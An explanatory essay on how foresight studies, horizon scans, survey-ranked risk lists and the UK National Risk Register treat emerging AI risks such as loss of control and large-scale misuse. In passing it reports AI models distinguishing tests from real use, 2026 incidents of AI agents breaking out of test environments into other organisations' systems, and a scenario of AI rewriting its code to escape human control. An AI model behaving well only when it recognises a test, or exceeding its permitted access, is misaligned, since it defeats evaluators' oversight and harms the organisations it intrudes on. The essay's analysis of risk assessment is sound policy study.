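# How strategic foresight, horizon scanning and national risk registers treat emerging AI risks

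## What these exercises are and which AI risks are at issue

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, used to test decisions rather than to predict one outcome. It usually starts with horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change that may matter later. A national risk register is a more practical tool. It is a government's public list of serious risks, each with a scenario and scores for likelihood and impact. Governments have long used these tools for floods, pandemics, wars and power cuts. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer subject and an awkward one to assess this way, because some of the risks that worry AI researchers are not events and some have no full precedent.

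### Three kinds of document

The documents differ most in their time horizon. A foresight review commonly covers about twenty years. It describes long-running trends and a few alternative scenarios for people whose decisions take decades to play out, such as defence planners. In 2021, for example, the US National Intelligence Council published a review with five scenarios for the world in 2040. A planner can test a decision that is due now against each scenario to see where it fails, without having to predict which scenario is right.

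A horizon list, which is shorter and blunter, is a published list of possible disruptions or risks, usually ordered by the results of an expert survey. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) is a well-known example, although the Forum is not a government. It is based on a survey of over 1,300 experts and covers risks in 2026, through 2028 and through 2036. In her preface, Saadia Zahidi, a managing director of the Forum, disclaims prediction and refers to a range of potential futures. Leaders and their staff use horizon lists to decide what to examine more closely. The lists show how worried a panel is, which is much less informative than a probability.

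Risk registers focus on the near term. The United Kingdom published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it contains 95 risks, 87 of them standalone and 8 linked scenarios. Assessors consider accidents and natural hazards over the next five years and malicious threats over the next two, because threats change faster. The National Risk Register (NRR) has a classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, the NSRA is used by central government and by local resilience forums, which bring police, fire and health services together to plan. These readers want information they can act on, such as how many pumps or hospital beds they would need and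 for how long.

### The working vocabulary

A weak signal is an early and ambiguous sign of a possible change. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use. This could mean that safety tests miss dangerous abilities, or it could matter little outside the laboratory. A horizon scanner has to record it before anyone knows which is true.

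A driver is a trend or force that shapes many outcomes, whereas an event can happen on a particular date. The Cabinet Office's 2026 implementation report on *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) lists El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, as one of several climate drivers of British weather. In past years, El Niño made a mild, wet and windy early winter more likely. It changes the odds of a flood, but the flood is the event that makes people evacuate.

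"Scenario" has two meanings in these exercises. In foresight work, a scenario is one of several possible futures, which are considered together to avoid assuming a single outcome. For instance, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote four scenarios of AI progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. In a risk register, a scenario describes one emergency in enough detail for planners to prepare for it, for example by ordering supplies. Britain uses the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of a risk once highly unlikely extremes are set aside.

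The remaining distinction, between acute and chronic risks, determines where AI is usually placed. Acute risks are discrete events that need an emergency response, and the UK government's examples are a major fire, a flood and a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are long-running problems that wear away security, the economy or ways of life, and can make acute risks worse. The government's examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence". Chronic risks have their own assessment method and their own document.

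### The AI risks

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments asked for a shared evidence base. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to its advisory panel. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI systems can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing code to answering questions in biology. The report sorts these risks into three groups.

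| Group | What belongs to it | Evidence before December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Criminal use of AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyber attacks; biological and chemical weapons | Fraud and blackmail well documented, but little systematic data; criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyber operations; several developers could not exclude that new models would help novices towards weapons |
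| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control | False information and faulty code are familiar failures; existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs; effects on people's ability to make informed choices | No effect on overall employment; some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations; early signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking |

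(In the European Union's AI Act the phrase "systemic risk" has another meaning, namely large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

The effects on jobs and on human judgement build up over years, so they fit the chronic heading fairly easily. The difficult cases for a risk register are frontier AI capabilities, loss of control and large-scale misuse, which do not correspond one-to-one with the three groups. Large-scale misuse is the more severe form of malicious use, and loss of control is one of the two kinds of malfunction. Fast-growing frontier capabilities are in none of the groups, and Bengio and colleagues treat them in their opening chapter as background to all the risks.

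That placing seems right, because capability growth is a rate of change. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it refers to keep changing. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight, could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. A year earlier the figure was under ten minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute first found that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 put the doubling time at under five. If the length doubles every five months, it grows from one hour to about five hours in a year. Task length is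 only a rough guide to danger, but assessors can't assign a likelihood to capability growth because it isn't a single event. It is a driver, which changes the likelihood and severity of other risks. The rate itself is also uncertain, since progress to 2030 could plateau, continue or speed up sharply. The British government acknowledges the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer of March 2026, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), wrote that the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress".

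Loss of control is an accident, with no human attacker, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 could not bring this about, but their judgement predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments into other organisations' computers. Risk assessors handle accidents well when they have a record of past failures, as with railways or chemical plants, but they have no such record for a full loss of control. The method for assessing this risk is also unsettled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July 2026, has a section on loss-of-control risk assessment, separate from those on testing systems and on their downstream effects.

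Some AI risks are also hard to classify. The Cabinet Office divides risks into malicious threats, which come from actors who seek to do harm, and non-malicious ones, such as accidents and natural hazards. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's network without anyone wanting it to could fit either category, because it would do the damage of an attack but arise like an accident. Assessors would have to choose a category to decide whether to look two years ahead or five.

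Large-scale misuse raises no such doubt. It is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm at national scale, through cyber attacks, biological weapons or mass deception. Assessors ask the usual questions about an attack (who wants to carry it out, who is able to, and what stands in the way), and AI mainly changes who is able to. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A defender could use the same agent to repair them, and the report does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Most recorded misuse consists of scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, which seriously harm their victims but would individually be too small in scale to reach the threshold of a national register.

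For all three, AI systems change faster than evidence about them becomes available. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The dilemma is especially acute for writers of risk registers because they have to assign each risk a number.

These risks have become pressing in the last months of 2026. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. By then the British government had also promised to prepare better for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, but a critic quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* found no timetable and no obligation on developers in its plans. Towards the end of the year,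 after a major AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". ITPro also reports that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

### Four coverage questions

Almost any government can point to a page on which the word "AI" occurs. To find out whether a risk has a real place in a document, it helps to put four questions, the coverage questions:

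- **Named:** is the risk there under a title of its own? A mention inside another entry is not enough. When the UK government observes that AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch, the named risk is still the cyber attack.
- **Described:** is there a scenario, with enough detail to plan against?
- **Scored:** are there values for likelihood and impact, so that a reader can compare this risk with others?
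- **Owned:** does a particular department have to answer for it?

The answers can differ for the same risk. A risk may have an owner but no score, or a vivid scenario in a foresight study but no owner anywhere. A horizon list usually names and ranks a risk, and its compilers shouldn't be faulted for leaving out a responsible ministry. A register is the only kind of document in which all four answers should be yes.

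River flooding in Britain is an example of a risk with a fairly precise name. The UK government's 2026 register lists it separately from flooding from the sea and from surface water.

*Fluvial flooding*, an entry in the Cabinet Office's 2023 risk register, describes a flood in a large urban area. After two weeks of rain, rivers rise over their defences at night and some banks give way. People are killed and injured. Many have to leave their homes, a good share of them needing help, and electricity and telephone services fail for days to weeks. The entry also includes a milder variation, with fewer breaches, and a worse one, in which surface water floods ground that is already saturated. A hospital manager or a water company can plan with this description because they know roughly how long the power will be off and that the flood will happen at night.

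The 2026 matrix rates river flooding 4 out of 5 for impact and puts its likelihood at 1 to 5 per cent. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* explains that this is the chance of the reasonable worst case happening at least once in the assessment period. The percentage therefore doesn't cover smaller floods, which are far more common.

The Cabinet Office says each risk belongs to a lead government department, normally the one that deals with the subject day to day. That department assesses the risk and must make sure that response and recovery plans exist. For floods in England, the Environment Agency leads preparation and response on the ground and shares national coordination with the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs. Responsibility can pass from one department to another as an emergency progresses. Under an older division of tasks, set out in the UK government's *UK National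 Leadership for Risk Identification Emergency Preparedness Response and Recovery*, the environment department leads the response to a serious flood and the housing department leads the recovery.

Other bodies and dedicated funding support the risk's owner. The river-flood entry refers to a forecasting centre that aims to give three days' warning, and to more than 100 specialist rescue teams on standby. A minister told the UK Parliament about a flood taskforce that brings four departments together with forecasters and farmers, and about £4.2 billion for flood defences over three years. Not all of this can be credited to the register, because floods happen often enough to justify funding without it. An entry also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In November 2026 the National Audit Office, the British public spending watchdog, reported on how departments manage their own risks.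 According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Watchdog Urges Government to Embed Risk Management into Decision Making*, 58% of the risk professionals the office polled said they typically come in too late to shape decisions.

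## How signals and trends are collected and sorted

Risk registers include floods because floods have happened many times. A new kind of risk has no such record, so someone has to notice it, write it down and persuade colleagues that it deserves attention. Governments organise this work through horizon scanning. *The Futures Toolkit* (British Government Office for Science, 2024) explains a scan step by step for officials who may never have done one. It also explains eleven other methods, some of which are used after a scan.

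A scanner in a British department might come across the finding by Bengio and colleagues that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Governments and developers judge models largely by testing them. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, evaluators can learn little from a good result about how it will behave elsewhere. This weakens the evidence on both misuse and loss of control. How a department would handle the finding is conjecture, but the published method shows where it could be overlooked or dropped.

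### The question, the sources and the record

A scan starts with a scoping question, which sets the subject and the period. The Government Office for Science gives the example of a transport project in which a team that asks about the future of the car is likely to miss changes in how people travel, which a question about mobility would bring in. It advises looking 10 or 20 years ahead, or further. The wording of the question can also affect whether scanners record the finding about tests. Scanners who ask how AI will change public services will collect material on productivity and staffing, and could reasonably leave the finding out. It would be one of the first things to record if they asked how the government will know whether an AI system is safe.

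The team, which should start with no more than ten people, then agrees where to look. The suggested sources include other organisations' scans, academic literature, trade journals, foreign newspapers, and the blogs and social media posts of leading researchers. Apart from interviews with experts, nearly all of these sources are published. That is a weakness for frontier AI, because a developer may know how a new model behaves for months before outsiders can read about it. Interviews help only if the people who know are free to talk. A team in a hurry can search other people's results in a "scan of scans", but the Office warns that this "will inevitably be out of date".

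Each scanner writes roughly one page a week on a single development, describing what it is, how it relates to the policy area and why it seems important. The page also includes a date, a link to the source, a category and a first guess at timescale and importance. Over six weeks, ten people produce about 60 pages. The Office tells them to include ideas that seem irrelevant at first, and to read original sources rather than secondhand accounts. Original sources matter here because a headline about AI cheating on tests would omit the caution with which Bengio and colleagues report the finding, and probably its connection with government testing.

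### Categories and clusters

The usual sorting scheme is PESTLE (political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental). A common variant, STEEP, drops the legal category. PESTLE is mainly a checklist for keeping the scan balanced. The team counts its pages in each category to avoid concentrating on one aspect, and the Office gives technology as its example of such an aspect. An AI finding therefore tends to fall in the category that the organisers are trying to limit.

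Filing the finding under "technological" is correct, but it then appears as one advance among many, next to better batteries and quantum sensors. Filing it under "legal" would draw attention to something more pressing for a government, that safety rules which rely on testing might stop working. A scanner can note both aspects in the text, but if the form has only one box for the category, most readers will see the finding under one heading.

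The team next groups the pages by PESTLE or by themes that emerge from the pages themselves, which the Office thinks are often more interesting. It suggests a half-day workshop for the analysis. Four hours for 60 pages allows at most four minutes a page, so participants have to work with groups. The page on test recognition would probably end up near others on AI agents that find software vulnerabilities and on AI-assisted fraud, and "AI and cyber security" would be a natural title for the group. That title suits most of the pages, but someone who reads only the title will think of hackers and network defences, and the problem with the tests doesn't depend on hackers.

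Participants also place each signal on a grid of likelihood and impact. Test recognition is hard to place because it is already happening, but the harm it might lead to is uncertain. A group that rates the observation itself will give it a high likelihood and, since it has hurt nobody yet, a low impact. A group that rates a serious accident with a model that had passed its tests will give it a low likelihood and a high impact. In the Office's version of the grid, both corners are labelled "Medium to low risks". Teams are told to cover unlikely drivers with a high impact, which partly corrects for this. But the final report should contain perhaps four to eight drivers, so a signal in either corner could easily be left out.

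### The futures wheel

A futures wheel can show why a finding that looks too technical to matter may be important. Participants write a development in the centre of a large sheet and imagine that it has already happened. They write its immediate effects around it, then the effects of those effects, and so on outwards. In the British version, a group of at least six people spends 90 minutes on one wheel, and the rings extend from one year ahead to as many as twenty.

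If the group puts "AI models recognise safety tests" in the centre, an immediate effect is that test results become less reliable. On one branch, regulators might then ask for other evidence and delay new models. On another, a hospital or ministry might adopt a model with a dangerous fault because its test results looked good, and this might lead to an emergency. Within two or three steps, the group has moved from a laboratory observation to something a minister would recognise as a risk. The group hasn't shown that the chain is likely, and the method does not require it to.

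*Explore the futures* (Muench, Asikainen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives participants ten minutes to choose a signal from a set of cards. They choose by curiosity, looking for one that is interesting, surprising or potentially impactful. They then look for effects in each STEEP category and keep the two most interesting per category. Every new effect must follow from the previous one but needs no direct link to the original signal. The results may contradict each other, and a different group may produce different ones. In one example, greater public scrutiny increases trust in governments because they are more open, or reduces it because scandals come out.

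Muench and colleagues describe subject knowledge as "helpful but not essential", and they tell facilitators not to offer examples because these might influence the results. This approach is adequate when everyone can understand a signal. But if nobody in the group follows AI research, they could easily take a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested as a sign that machines are becoming conscious, and spend the hour discussing that. The facilitator could ask a guiding question, but would need to know the subject to notice the mistake. For its own workshops on drivers, the Government Office for Science recommends bringing in outside experts or a list researched beforehand. Either would probably solve the problem if the organisers realise that the group lacks the necessary knowledge.

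### From the short list to scenarios or scores

The next workshop turns the material into drivers. At least six people spend about two hours writing short phrases that include a direction of change, and place them on a second grid that plots importance against certainty. The *Driver Mapping* worksheet includes coloured dots for voting in its list of materials. Important drivers with a fairly certain outcome call for action now, and important but uncertain ones go to scenario writers. Of the less important drivers, the team tracks the uncertain ones and sets aside the rest. It also picks out the three to five most important drivers.

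At this point, a group can easily replace a hazard with a driver. "AI models increasingly recognise safety tests" is an acceptable phrase, but a group with many pages on AI and few places on its list will be tempted to cover them all with "rapid progress in AI". That is accurate and important as a driver, but it no longer describes how something could go wrong.

How much this matters depends on who receives the list. In the Office's standard method, scenario writers choose two uncertainties as the axes of a square, which gives four future worlds. Fast or slow progress in AI makes a good axis, but the failure of safety tests will then appear in one of those worlds only if somebody in the room remembers it. A broad driver is also useful for a horizon list such as the Joint Research Centre's list of 40 risks, a long-range review such as NATO's, or Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis. It is harder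 to use in a risk register, where each entry needs an event with victims and a duration, because somebody would have to invent such an event for "rapid progress in AI".

### Permanent scans in Brussels and Singapore

The European Union scans continuously, whereas a British team can run a scan for a single project and then stop. The EU scan serves the nine institutions and bodies that form the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS). The European Commission's *ESPAS Horizon Scanning* page describes the process. Scanners post "signs of new", which are facts about recent developments, on a shared platform. At monthly workshops, participants look for connections among these signs and imagine what they might lead to. Participants in further workshops then choose the three potentially most important results from about 20.

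According to the EU Policy Lab's *Peering into the Future* (2024), nearly 200 scanners had found more than 1,000 signs by January 2024, from which four reports had presented around 100 signals. The workshops had merged or dropped the rest before most policymakers saw anything.

ESPAS's *Horizon Scanning* page lists the three priorities from each of eleven issues between July 2022 and September 2026. Two of these 33 titles, "AI-Generated worlds" and "Artificial moral agents", clearly refer to AI. This count doesn't prove neglect, because the scan looks for matters that seem marginal today, and AI as a whole was far from marginal by 2026. Specific findings about frontier models were still marginal, but none are among the 15 signals that ESPAS presented in March 2026.

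AI appears there within other subjects, such as attempts to decode animal communication. The item closest to a frontier risk, on automated science, describes AI-guided robots that run experiments and "cloud labs" to which scientists submit experiments remotely. A biosecurity specialist would want to know who besides scientists could submit experiments. ESPAS raised the ethics of keeping science connected to society's values and the effect on public trust. These concerns are reasonable, but they would give a reader responsible for preparing against biological attack little reason to examine the item further.

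Singapore built scanning into its security administration. RSIS (2020), a Singaporean school of international studies, traces the programme to a security review that led to a new national framework in 2004. In 2005 the deputy prime minister, Tony Tan, announced a Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS) capability to help the country "anticipate and deal with shocks". Singapore Management University's announcement *SMU & National Security Coordination Secretariat partner on pilot RAHS Outreach Initiative* (2007) describes software that helps analysts pick up weak signals and a pilot in which students would learn to use it. *Integrating Foresight into Policy* (Brockmann, 2013), an interview with the programme's director, Lock Pin Chew, mentions a January 2012 reorganisation into three centres, called Think, Solutions and Experimentation.

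Singapore's procedure differs from the British one in the planning work that surrounds the scan. *WOG IRM in Singapore* (Ng, 2013), a set of slides on risk management across the whole government, showed horizon scanning alongside scenario planning and a national security risk register. Scenario planning was also part of the yearly planning and budget cycles. On paper, an unusual finding about AI would therefore have a shorter route to the people who prepare for emergencies. These are mostly insiders' descriptions of an organisation and are more than a decade old, so they can't settle whether Singapore spots AI risks any sooner. NSCS, the security secretariat in the prime minister's office, still says its work includes identifying emergent security risks.

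### Scanning with AI

The Joint Research Centre began developing automated scanning in 2018. *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025) lists 221 early-stage technologies identified with the help of software that searched scientific articles and patents. The researchers sorted these technologies into twelve clusters, one of them for AI and machine learning. One of their measures is "activeness", the share of all documents on a topic since 1996 that appeared between 2021 and 2023. If 150 of a topic's 200 documents came from those three years, it would score 75%.

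The method is systematic and easy to repeat, but it is slow. The report came out in 2025 but used articles only up to June 2023. The method also misses anything that isn't in a journal or a patent, including much of the evidence on frontier models, such as the documents that companies publish with a new release. Because it looks for technologies, it is unlikely to find a flaw in the way governments test them.

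Language models can process more varied material, and foresight staff have adopted them quickly. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), by the World Economic Forum with the OECD, reports a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work. Of these users, 60% applied it to horizon scanning and 69% to analysing or clustering trends, mostly with ordinary commercial tools. They cited saving time most often as a benefit. In the public sector, 53% of respondents thought they had the relevant skills, compared with 93% in the private sector. Confidentiality rules also limit how some officials can use such tools. Many respondents worried about invented facts and bias. They also noted that AI draws on existing knowledge, which makes it less suited to finding what is new.

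All this is self-reported by members of three foresight networks. There have also been some practical trials. In *Human Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, Picavet, Maroni and colleagues report on an Australian state government's pilot with language models and conclude that AI could improve scenario generation. Queensland University of Technology's *Outsmarting uncertainty* claims a 60% cut in costs in its full title. Lower costs are welcome, but they don't show that a tool picks out the right signals.

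Measuring that would require checking, for a past period, how many of the developments that later mattered the tool had flagged and how many false alarms it had raised. No government seems to have published such a test. It would be hard to run fairly on a language model, because the model's training text already contains the outcome. Scanners may also need help interpreting signals more than they need faster collection. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, which draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, lists the interpretation of early signals among the challenges, and a tool that delivers 600 pages to a half-day workshop would make interpretation harder.

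### Breadth and depth

People who run scans have a good answer to much of this criticism, which is that a scan is meant to be broad and someone else should supply the depth. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, treats scanning as the part of foresight that gathers intelligence, distinct from the work of interpreting it. Muench and colleagues want varied groups and a varied set of cards because the purpose is to think beyond familiar topics. A panel of AI researchers would certainly understand the finding about tests, but it would be less likely to notice that hospitals, insurers or courts had begun to rely on those tests, and a good part of the risk comes from that reliance.

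Institutions can also study a single field in depth. In April 2024 the European Commission held a workshop solely on quantum technologies, where specialists examined signals from experts, literature, patents and research projects. A government could hold a similar workshop on frontier AI.

This defence is convincing for the scan itself, but it assumes that the specialists who come later will receive enough detail to know what to examine, and "rapid progress in AI" doesn't give them that. Fixing this could take little work, because every scanner's page already links to its source. The team could keep those links attached to each cluster and list each hazard separately from the driver behind it. The short list would then have one line for rapid progress in AI, which scenario writers can vary, and another for a dangerous model that passes its safety tests, which a register team could at least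 try to score.

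## Horizon lists ranked by survey

A scan can give a government dozens of possible disruptions without showing which to examine first. A horizon list ranks them. Staff write the entries, a panel scores them, and the staff combine the scores. The details of this procedure greatly affect where AI risks rank. In the World Economic Forum's latest survey, one panel placed the same AI risk eighth, thirtieth and fifth, depending on the question and the period.

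### From entries to scores

*Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), from the Canadian government's foresight centre, Policy Horizons Canada, ranks 35 disruptions. Staff drew them up from a literature review, interviews and workshops, and wrote each one in the present tense, as if it had already happened. Around 500 officials, foresight experts and other stakeholders then scored each disruption from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, and estimated how many years away it was. Policy Horizons averaged the answers and ranked the disruptions by likelihood and impact combined. "People cannot tell what is true and what is not" came first, at an estimated three years away, followed by the collapse of ecosystems.

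"Artificial intelligence runs wild" came sixth and was placed about six years away, around 2030. It was tenth for likelihood and missed the top ten for impact. The entry describes a society that can't keep up with AI and doesn't widely understand where and how people are using it, rather than the unstoppable machine its title suggests. In their commentary, staff mention developers who cut corners to stay ahead, regulation that comes too late, bias, loss of privacy, and heavy use of energy and water. They come closest to describing loss of control when they say AI might exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but they don't say whether a person would have told it to. Only the title supports using the sixth place as evidence that Canadian experts fear losing control of AI.

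Large-scale misuse of AI is spread across other entries. Mass deception falls under the top-ranked disruption, whose description includes AI-generated content. The panel ranked cyber attacks that disable critical infrastructure fourth and placed them four years away. "Homemade bioweapons go viral", in which individuals make cheap and powerful weapons with readily available technology, is in none of the published top-ten lists, and its description doesn't mention AI. These scores don't show how worried the panel was about AI as a whole, because nobody asked the panel how much of each disruption would be due to AI.

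Policy Horizons staff also picked out eight "underanticipated" disruptions that they thought deserved more attention than their survey scores suggested. One was a world war, which had the highest impact score but missed the combined top ten. This is a sensible correction, since people may rate something as unlikely because they find it hard to imagine. The same could be true of homemade bioweapons or a more drastic AI scenario, but the staff chose neither. Policy Horizons did later produce a separate study on AI.

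### What averaging hides

A combined score lowers the rank of events that are very harmful but unlikely. Less obviously, the order can also depend on whether scores are averaged before or after they are multiplied. The table shows four invented risks, scored from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. The third column multiplies the panel's average likelihood by its average impact. The last column multiplies each respondent's two scores, then averages the products.

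| Scores given (likelihood, impact) | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|
| Half the panel 5 and 5, half 1 and 1 | 9 | 13 |
| Everyone 3 and 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Half the panel 5 and 1, half 1 and 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Everyone 4 and 3 | 12 | 12 |

If the staff publish only average likelihood and average impact, the first three risks look identical, because all three average 3 on both. Yet half of the first panel sees a likely catastrophe, the second panel sees a moderate problem, and nobody on the third panel sees a risk that is both likely and serious. The ranking can also depend on how the staff combine the scores. The fourth risk ranks above the first, 12 to 9, when they multiply the two averages, but below it, 12 to 13, when they multiply each panelist's likelihood and impact scores and then average the results.

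The two methods differ by what statisticians call the covariance, a measure of how far two sets of scores rise and fall together:

average of (likelihood × impact) = average likelihood × average impact + covariance

On the first panel, every respondent is 2 points above the average on both scales or 2 points below it on both. Both 2 × 2 and −2 × −2 make 4, so the covariance is 4 and the result is 9 + 4 = 13. On the third panel, the scores move in opposite directions, so the covariance is −4 and the result is 9 − 4 = 5.

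Policy Horizons doesn't state whether it added or multiplied its averages. Adding would avoid the discrepancy, because the first panel's totals of 10 and 2 average 6, which is also the sum of its averages. But it would still hide the split between those two totals.

I would not want to defend 13 as the true score, because every panelist's product was either 25 or 1. A planner would want to know that half the panel expects an emergency, and why. Loss of control could plausibly divide a panel this way, since people who think it likely probably have very capable systems in mind and so also expect it to be severe. A five-point scale also has a ceiling, so someone who gives 5 to the collapse of a health service can't give a higher score to a disaster that kills a large part of humanity.

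### The Delphi method and "loss of power by humans"

The Delphi method is meant to address disagreement while the survey is still running. Participants answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, a minister's adviser should carry no more weight than a junior researcher with a better argument. Agreement at the end may mean that participants learned from one another, but it may also mean that some gave way to the majority.

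The Joint Research Centre's *Risks on the Horizon* (2024) used a real-time Delphi survey, in which participants could revise their answers without waiting for a new round. To develop the list of risks, more than 60 workshop participants built ten futures wheels around fictional newspaper articles from the future. Researchers merged the resulting 135 mentions of risk into 40 risks and sorted these into ten clusters. Then 92 people took part in the survey, 68 of whom answered every question. Of the survey participants, 45% worked in the public sector and 28% in academia, and 62% had dealt with risk for at least five years.

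They rated each risk on two scales taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

- **Scope** is personal, local, global, trans-generational (several generations) or pan-generational (all or almost all generations).
- **Severity** is imperceptible, endurable or crushing, where crushing means that the risk causes death or completely ruins life.

A risk that is both pan-generational and crushing counts as potentially existential. The Centre left out likelihood and timing because it thinks governments should prepare for very serious risks whatever their probability. That is defensible for a first look, but it means the results can't be used to decide which of two such risks is more pressing.

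The Centre classified each risk by the most frequent answer on each scale. For "loss of power by humans", 53% chose pan-generational and 50% chose crushing, which made it one of three potentially existential risks, together with environmental degradation and environmental disasters. As with the Canadian averages, these separate results don't show how many respondents chose both answers and so considered the risk existential. If the same people answered both questions, at least 3% must have chosen both, because the two percentages add up to 103, and at most 50% could have.

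The Centre also departed from its own rule. For environmental disasters, 48% chose trans-generational and only 25% pan-generational, which should have put this risk one level lower. The Centre placed armed conflict on that lower level, although 71% of participants called it crushing, many more than said the same of loss of power by humans. The label "existential" is therefore not very informative. But the Centre published the percentages behind it, which is more than most horizon lists offer, and readers can spot these problems only because it did.

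A larger difficulty is that participants may have rated different things, some an uncontrollable AI system and others a parliament in which animals are represented. The risk belongs to a cluster called "End of dominance of humans". The text on this cluster discusses growing reliance on AI and a shift in power if AI surpasses human abilities, and includes loss of control in a list of threats. It also discusses legal rights for animals and ecosystems, and the most explicit route it describes to a loss of human power is political representation for non-humans. Participants commented on both subjects, writing that machines could be deactivated and that people could limit the effects of any rights they had granted to nature.

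Participants complained that they had too little context to judge the risks. The Centre had withheld it to avoid steering them. The Centre was right not to hint at how bad a risk might be, but it could still have said what the risk was.

The wording has since changed in the European Commission's *Polycrisis Exploration Workshop* (2025), a set of risk cards for discussions with policymakers. Its card on loss of power by humans starts with reduced human oversight and control of areas such as energy, finance and security. It still mentions the rights of nature and animals, but adds a "darker scenario" in which AI modifies its own code and escapes human control. The new wording is much closer to what AI researchers mean by loss of control. But the 2024 panel didn't see this card, so quoting its rating with the new text misrepresents what the panel judged.

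### Two years or ten

The World Economic Forum ran its survey from 12 August to 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and used 1,302 after removing duplicates and those completed in under two minutes. Of the 33 risks on the list, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" is the one that concerns AI directly.

Respondents first chose the single risk most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale in 2026. About 4% chose AI, placing it eighth. In a separate question, 1,105 people rated how severe each risk would be over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 to 7. The World Economic Forum ranked the risks by their simple average scores, and AI came thirtieth over two years and fifth over ten. The Forum reports that this is the largest rise in rank of any risk between the two periods.

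AI ranks eighth for the coming year but thirtieth for the coming two, probably because the first ranking counts votes and the second averages scores. The votes are spread over 33 risks, so some 50 people who regard AI as the most pressing danger can lift it into the top ten. Inequality, in tenth place, had 3%, or roughly 13 votes fewer than AI. The same 50 people can do little to raise an average over more than a thousand, most of whom may think that AI will do limited harm by 2028. This would fit a divided panel like the first one in the table, although the published ranks can't confirm it.

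The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see the harm from AI as still fairly distant, or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and disinformation. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second over the two-year horizon, and cyber insecurity ranked sixth. If respondents counted AI-made propaganda under the first and AI-assisted hacking under the second, the AI entry would cover only the remaining harms. Its low rank would then reflect how the Forum divided its list rather than a lack of concern about AI. A survey could test this by asking how much AI contributes to each of the other risks.

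The increase in AI's severity score is among the largest, so the panel did expect AI itself to get worse. Its rise to fifth place may also partly reflect other risks falling, since geoeconomic confrontation drops 18 places between the two periods. The ten-year period starts now and respondents gave no date within it, so a high score doesn't mean that the harm will arrive in 2036.

It is also unclear what kind of harm respondents had in mind. The World Economic Forum's chapter on long-term AI risk covers labour markets, societies and military uses. A respondent who expects mass unemployment and one who expects an AI system to escape human control can both give the AI entry a 7, and the average does not show the difference.

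### Wording and panels

Even small changes in wording make results hard to compare. In 2025 the World Economic Forum renamed "Cyber espionage and warfare" as "Cyber insecurity", and the risk entered the top ten for the coming year in the same survey. Cyber attacks had become more frequent and sophisticated, so the concern may well be real. But the new name sounds broader, and could include a criminal attack on a supermarket, which few people would call espionage or war. The Forum says the basic concept stayed broadly the same. To separate the effect of the new name from a real rise in concern, it would have had to show the old name to half of the respondents and the new one to the rest.

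Events also affect the rankings. Insurance Journal (2026) pointed out that respondents answered before the American attack on Venezuela in January. They also answered before the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. In a single year, crime and illicit economic activity fell 14 places in the ten-year ranking, while AI rose by one. Long-term worry about AI therefore looks fairly stable, at least among the kind of people the Forum surveys.

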